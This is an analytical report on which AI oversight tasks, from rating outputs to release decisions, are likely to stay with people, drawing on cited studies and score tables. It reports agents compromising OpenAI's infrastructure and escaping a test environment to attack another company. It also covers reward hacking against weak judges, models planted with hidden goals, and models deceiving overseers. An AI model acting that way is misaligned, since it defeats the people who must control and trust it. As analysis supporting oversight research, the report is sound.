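In interviews, however, the researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. People came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled, but agents helped produce some of the main insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Even so, OpenAI concludes that "humans are still central to AI development", as quoted on TechRadar (Udinmwen, 2026).

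### Reviewing code

AI has been useful for reviewing code for some time. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by AI. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, although it also reported some errors that didn't exist.

An AI reviewer has to know what a project's owners want as well as find bugs. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests, often for reasons that depend on the project. Code for serving models, for example, still needs a human reviewer, since three-quarters of the agents' attempts at it either failed or needed help. Usually, AI comments first and a person approves the change.

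Agents now do more of the troubleshooting around code. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel where people asked these questions instead.

### Auditing a model's behaviour

Auditors look for harmful or unexpected behaviour, or dangerous abilities, that nobody has yet noticed in a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR had access to it for ten business days and ran a few of its own tests. One was an open-ended research project with a written report, and another was a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget.

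Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An AI could run the tests, but much of an outside auditor's work is finding out what a company knows and deciding how much to believe it.

Automated audits are best at searching through large numbers of conversations. In October 2025, Anthropic released a tool in which one model plays the user and simulates any documents and software the scenario needs, while another scores the result. Anthropic tried 111 scenarios on 14 models, or 1,554 combinations. If each combination took half an hour, a person would need about 19 working weeks to act out and score one conversation for each.

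Investigating a single hidden flaw is harder. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden, unwanted goal, and three of four human teams discovered it within three days. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent, which found the goal in 13% of attempts. When a second agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Another agent, built to test models broadly, found seven of ten flaws that Anthropic had planted in different models.

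Those agents ran on models more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better. A planted flaw is also easier to score than a real one, because the researchers know what the auditor should find. In a real audit nobody knows what there is to find, so a clean result may mean that the model is safe or that the auditor looked in the wrong place. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents as significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries than at engineering work that is easy to check. An auditor needs both of those weaker skills to decide where to look.

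### Designing evaluations

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, though, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently reach the bar and still not be something METR would use. The standard is demanding, and many first drafts by people would probably fail it too.

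In an earlier test, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, which suggests that the models lack some of the judgment needed to design evaluations. Someone designing an evaluation has to make both choices before writing any code, and a mistake in either can make the results useless even if the code works.

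The update includes only a few tasks of this kind, and most of its human times are estimates. That makes it hard to predict when a model will produce a usable design. Nobody knows how far above the bar a design must be before researchers rely on it, so even a rating that rises from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year doesn't show that usable designs are close.

### Judging research claims

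In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. The task resembles reviewing a research paper, because the reader has to decide how well the reasons support the conclusion, and no program can supply the answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

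Epoch AI found similar weaknesses outside philosophy when it tried six recent models on its staff's work in November and graded the results by hand. None met its standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so benchmark scores would have been a poor guide to which model did this work better.

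Some claims take less judgement to check. On October 6, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a program can check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it, and it revised 14 others. More corrections followed later in the month. AI can now produce results faster than experts can read them, and any result without a formal proof still needs a careful reader.

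A claim about a whole company is much harder to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers tried to establish whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

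Much of the confidential evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's reputation. An AI reviewer might analyse the same evidence just as well, but it would need to earn similar trust before outsiders accepted its verdict.

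### Deciding whether to release or pause

In September OpenAI said that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. On its own, that is weak evidence that agents do little planning, because a decision to stop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

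OpenAI made several such decisions this summer. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

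AI contributes to these decisions by testing the models and summarising the results, but it doesn't weigh the risk to the public against the harm from delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the pace of AI progress to depend increasingly on how much confidence companies have in their monitoring. Kahn points out a tension between Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common and his argument that the need for defensive systems is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. More test results wouldn't settle which of these should take priority.

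Even a firm decision to hold back one model may change less than expected. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Anyone who decides to pause a model therefore also has to decide how the freed computing may be used in the meantime.

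## Which oversight tasks each predictor says will stay human

The scoring rules for the fourteen tasks also apply to oversight, with two changes. The data score counts what exists in late 2026 instead of 2015. Verifiability now means how easily the overseer's verdict can be checked, so approving an action scores badly if nobody can soon tell whether the approval was a mistake. A score of 1 again means AI is predicted to take over early. The last column names the predictor that best fits who does the task now.

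| Oversight task | Thinking time | Task length | Verifiability | Data | Predictor the present state favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a model's output | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | none: all put it early |
| Screening a conversation for misuse | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | none: all put it early |
| Approving an agent's action | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | verifiability, for risky actions |
| Watching a training run | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | verifiability |
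| Reviewing a code change | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | verifiability, narrowly |
| Auditing a model's behaviour | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | thinking time, narrowly |
| Designing a useful evaluation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | none: all put it late |
| Judging a research claim | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | thinking time and verifiability |
| Deciding whether to release or pause | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | any except task length |

Designing evaluations scores 4 on thinking time, task length and verifiability, and 3 on data availability, where the maximum is 3, so all four predict that it will stay with people. Their other predictions differ. Thinking time adds research claims and release decisions, task length adds training runs and audits, and data availability adds audits and release decisions. Verifiability adds the most tasks, namely audits, research claims, release decisions and the approval of risky actions.

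### Where the forecasts conflict

Approving an action takes a few seconds, so both measures of human effort predict that it will be among the first tasks automated. But software already approves routine actions while people still approve risky ones, and human effort can't explain this split because both kinds take about the same time to approve. How soon a mistake would be noticed and how much harm it would do explain it better. For example, if an agent asks permission to change who can read a folder, approving the change may look harmless until someone copies confidential files months later.

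Watching a training run, by contrast, takes weeks, but many faults give a clear signal within minutes, such as a machine stopping or the error rate jumping. AI agents now do most of this work, which is evidence against task length as a predictor. Task length predicts better if it means the length of the longest part that can't be usefully divided, because each check takes only minutes. Neither version of task length accounts for a model that is learning to deceive its overseers, since the usual signals may look normal.

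A release decision can take an afternoon once the evidence is ready, so task length predicts that AI will automate it sooner than an audit. But release decisions are rare, and it is hard to judge from the outcome whether one was right. A company that releases a model without problems may have been lucky, and if it holds the model back, nobody learns what would have happened. People still make these decisions, as verifiability and data availability would predict, but they might keep making them even if AI could do it well.

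A rough overall comparison sorts the tasks into three groups. AI mostly does the rating, screening and watching; AI and people share approvals, code review and audits; and people mostly do the rest. This gives 27 pairs of tasks from different groups. The concordance with this order is 0.89 for verifiability, 0.83 for thinking time, 0.76 for data availability and 0.69 for task length.

Changing a single score can shift these figures a lot, and hindsight may have influenced the scores. If watching a training run scores 4 for verifiability because the worst faults are hidden, the figure for verifiability falls to 0.76. If the length of that task is taken to be one check, the figure for task length rises to 0.85. Thinking time does better here than on other recent work, perhaps because people are least willing to hand over the judgements they think about longest.

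### The missing right answers

Oversight differs from most work in a way that none of the scores fully captures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, develop the problem for research on making AI safe. Applied to oversight in general, the argument has four premises:

1. To train an AI checker, or to measure how good it is, someone needs cases with known right verdicts.
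2. Where right verdicts are cheap to get, a company can use them directly and has less need of an overseer's judgement.
3. The most important judgements, such as whether a new model will behave safely after release, have no known right answer when people must make them. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model just to find out.
4. Human approval is a poor substitute, because people misjudge such cases in systematic ways. Training on approval rewards whatever looks right, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

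AI will therefore be slow to become reliable at the most important oversight, and nobody will be able to show when it has.

The second premise is too strong for some tasks. A company knows the right verdict on many past conversations but still needs to screen the millions of new ones. The argument therefore applies much more to audits, evaluations, research claims and release decisions than to rating or screening.

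It also doesn't show that people do these tasks well, since they lack the right answers too. Bowkis and colleagues accept this. They argue that later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but a wrong safety verdict could lead to harm before anyone catches it. They expect AI's errors to be harder to spot than people's, because AI makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and produces more work than reviewers can read carefully. Both people and AI are unreliable at these tasks, so the case for keeping people depends on how the two compare, which few studies have tested.

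### Planting errors

Researchers can create right answers by planting errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported all its measures. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when reviewers pool their findings.

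In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best AI systems caught 61% and 71% of errors planted in astrophysics papers and 77% and 81% in machine-learning papers. Two open models built to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3%. In a trial described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 221 human reviewers at a medical journal found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. The papers and errors differed between the two studies, so these rates don't show that AI is the better reviewer.

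The main objection is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud (2026) tested this in *RTLReviewBench* by giving 12 models two versions of each of 42 chip designs, one with a planted bug and one with a bug that an AI had made while writing the code. The models missed the planted bug in 9 of 504 reviews and the real bug in 28 of 504. A company that relied on the planted bugs would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of about three.

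Training on planted errors can work even less well. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to notice mistakes inserted into their reasoning. On simple Sudoku puzzles, one model recognised 94% of inserted mistakes but only 8% of the mistakes that a version of itself had made naturally. On multiplication, another model recognised 83% of inserted mistakes but only 20% of natural ones. The inserted mistakes included exact copies of 99% of a sample of natural ones, so poor coverage isn't an obvious explanation for the drop.

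Checkers seem to learn better from real errors than from artificial ones. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), a checker trained on one model's real mistakes also improved at checking other models and other kinds of table. A checker trained on artificial mistakes improved on familiar material but got worse on a financial test set. However, someone has to find real mistakes before they can be used for training, and finding them is the original problem. Planted errors are most useful as a minimum test, since a checker that finds them may still miss the errors that matter.

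### Splitting a judgement into parts

A hard judgement may consist of easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) briefly describes iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. For instance, the decision to release a model might depend on whether it helps people make weapons, whether it hides its abilities and whether the company can shut it down.

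AI can already score work against written criteria when no single answer is right. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses such scores to train models, but notes that the main challenge in open-ended tasks is specifying useful criteria. The overseer still has to decide what to check.

AI can do a lot to reduce a failure once people have made it measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. One agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released one. According to the paper, this result covers those ten failures and not the model's overall safety. The result fits the forecast from verifiability well, because people had already identified the failures and learned to measure them.

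Bowkis and colleagues raise two problems with splitting a task into parts. Some parts still need judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the real one. The results are also hard to combine. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. A reviewer could check every study correctly and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

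### Debate between models

In a debate, one AI argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a weaker judge decides. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once someone points it out, even if it couldn't have found the flaw alone.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this during training at Google DeepMind. A model solved mathematics problems and earned rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic to argue against it, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when training used the real answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic needed a word limit because it otherwise learned to win nearly every debate by writing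 at length.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, and found that adding a critic helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

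People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed non-experts debates about unfamiliar science and technology, after arranging for about half of the participants to start with a false belief. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

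Carro and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on fully automated oversight. But the results are weak grounds for preferring a human judge. Both models were far more accurate than the people even after the debate, partly because the people's false beliefs lowered their starting score. The results are better evidence for giving human overseers a critic than for reserving the final judgment for humans.

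### From easy cases to hard ones

A checker might learn from cases with known answers and then apply the skill to cases without them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training on two kinds of problem, using an AI model to mark both. At least in mathematics, problems with easily checked answers were slightly worse preparation, producing a score of 41.2, compared with 43.4 for problems with answers that are hard to check.

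The researchers could measure that difference only because they could score the final test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such scoring isn't possible for the oversight judgements that matter most. They give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may learn to predict their results perfectly and still design bad tests.

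They suggest practising on questions that experts can answer but novices can't, and on research completed after the model's training data ends. Both would supply right answers for judgements that look hard at the time. This should help most with research claims, which later work often settles, and least with release decisions, where the right answer may never be known. On this argument, people should be able to trust AI to judge research claims well before they can trust it to judge releases.

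### Tasks that people keep by rule or choice

Some oversight tasks remain with people because AI does them badly. Clear examples are designing evaluations, judging research claims and deciding where to look in an audit. People would probably hand over much of this work if AI could do it well.

Release decisions are different because better AI performance wouldn't settle who should have the authority to make them. Whoever decides has to weigh one group's risk against another's benefit, and the public needs someone to hold responsible if the release goes badly. Catalini and colleagues expect people who can guarantee an AI's work, and accept liability for it, to become more valuable as the work gets cheaper. Both performance and accountability matter in approving risky actions, since AI still makes mistakes there and companies want a person to answer for them.

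Another reason to keep people in oversight is that an AI system may end up judging itself or a closely related model. A model that shares training data with the model it audits may also share its blind spots. Using a different company's model only partly solves this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose errors overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent votes.

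The European Union's AI Act makes part of this preference a legal duty. Its *Article 14* requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

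The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets start dates of December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

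Article 14 lets the amount of human oversight vary with the risk, so software could still approve routine actions. It covers systems in use, so it is relevant to approving their actions and stopping them, but not to designing evaluations or deciding whether to release a model. Its strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Where that rule applies, people will still have to do the check, however accurate AI becomes.

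A rule can keep a person in the job without ensuring that the person notices errors. An organisation could test whether its reviewers do by adding known bad cases to their queue, as researchers do with AI reviewers. Catalini and colleagues also warn that if firms automate the junior tasks on which experts train, they will run short of people able to check AI when they need them most.

### What would refute each forecast

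A fair test of these forecasts has to measure what AI can do, because a law or company policy could keep people doing a task for decades after AI masters it. The test should also use scores set in advance.

| Predictor | Should stay human longest | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | evaluations, research claims, release decisions | AI designs evaluations that researchers adopt, but still approves risky actions less reliably than people |
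| Task length | training runs, audits, evaluations | AI watches whole runs as reliably as engineers do, but still can't judge a research claim that takes an expert a day |
| Verifiability | risky approvals, audits, evaluations, research claims, release decisions | AI predicts which research claims will hold up as well as experts do, but still reviews code worse than maintainers |
| Data availability | audits, evaluations, release decisions | AI matches expert auditors while records of past audits remain scarce, but still reviews code worse than maintainers |

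The forecast based on task length is the closest to being proven wrong, because agents already do most of the monitoring. It would still hold if agents miss many more faults than engineers do, or if task length should be measured by a single check.

The claim that people keep release decisions by choice also needs testing. If companies hand those decisions to AI soon after it does well in a fair evaluation, then people had kept them because AI wasn't yet good enough.
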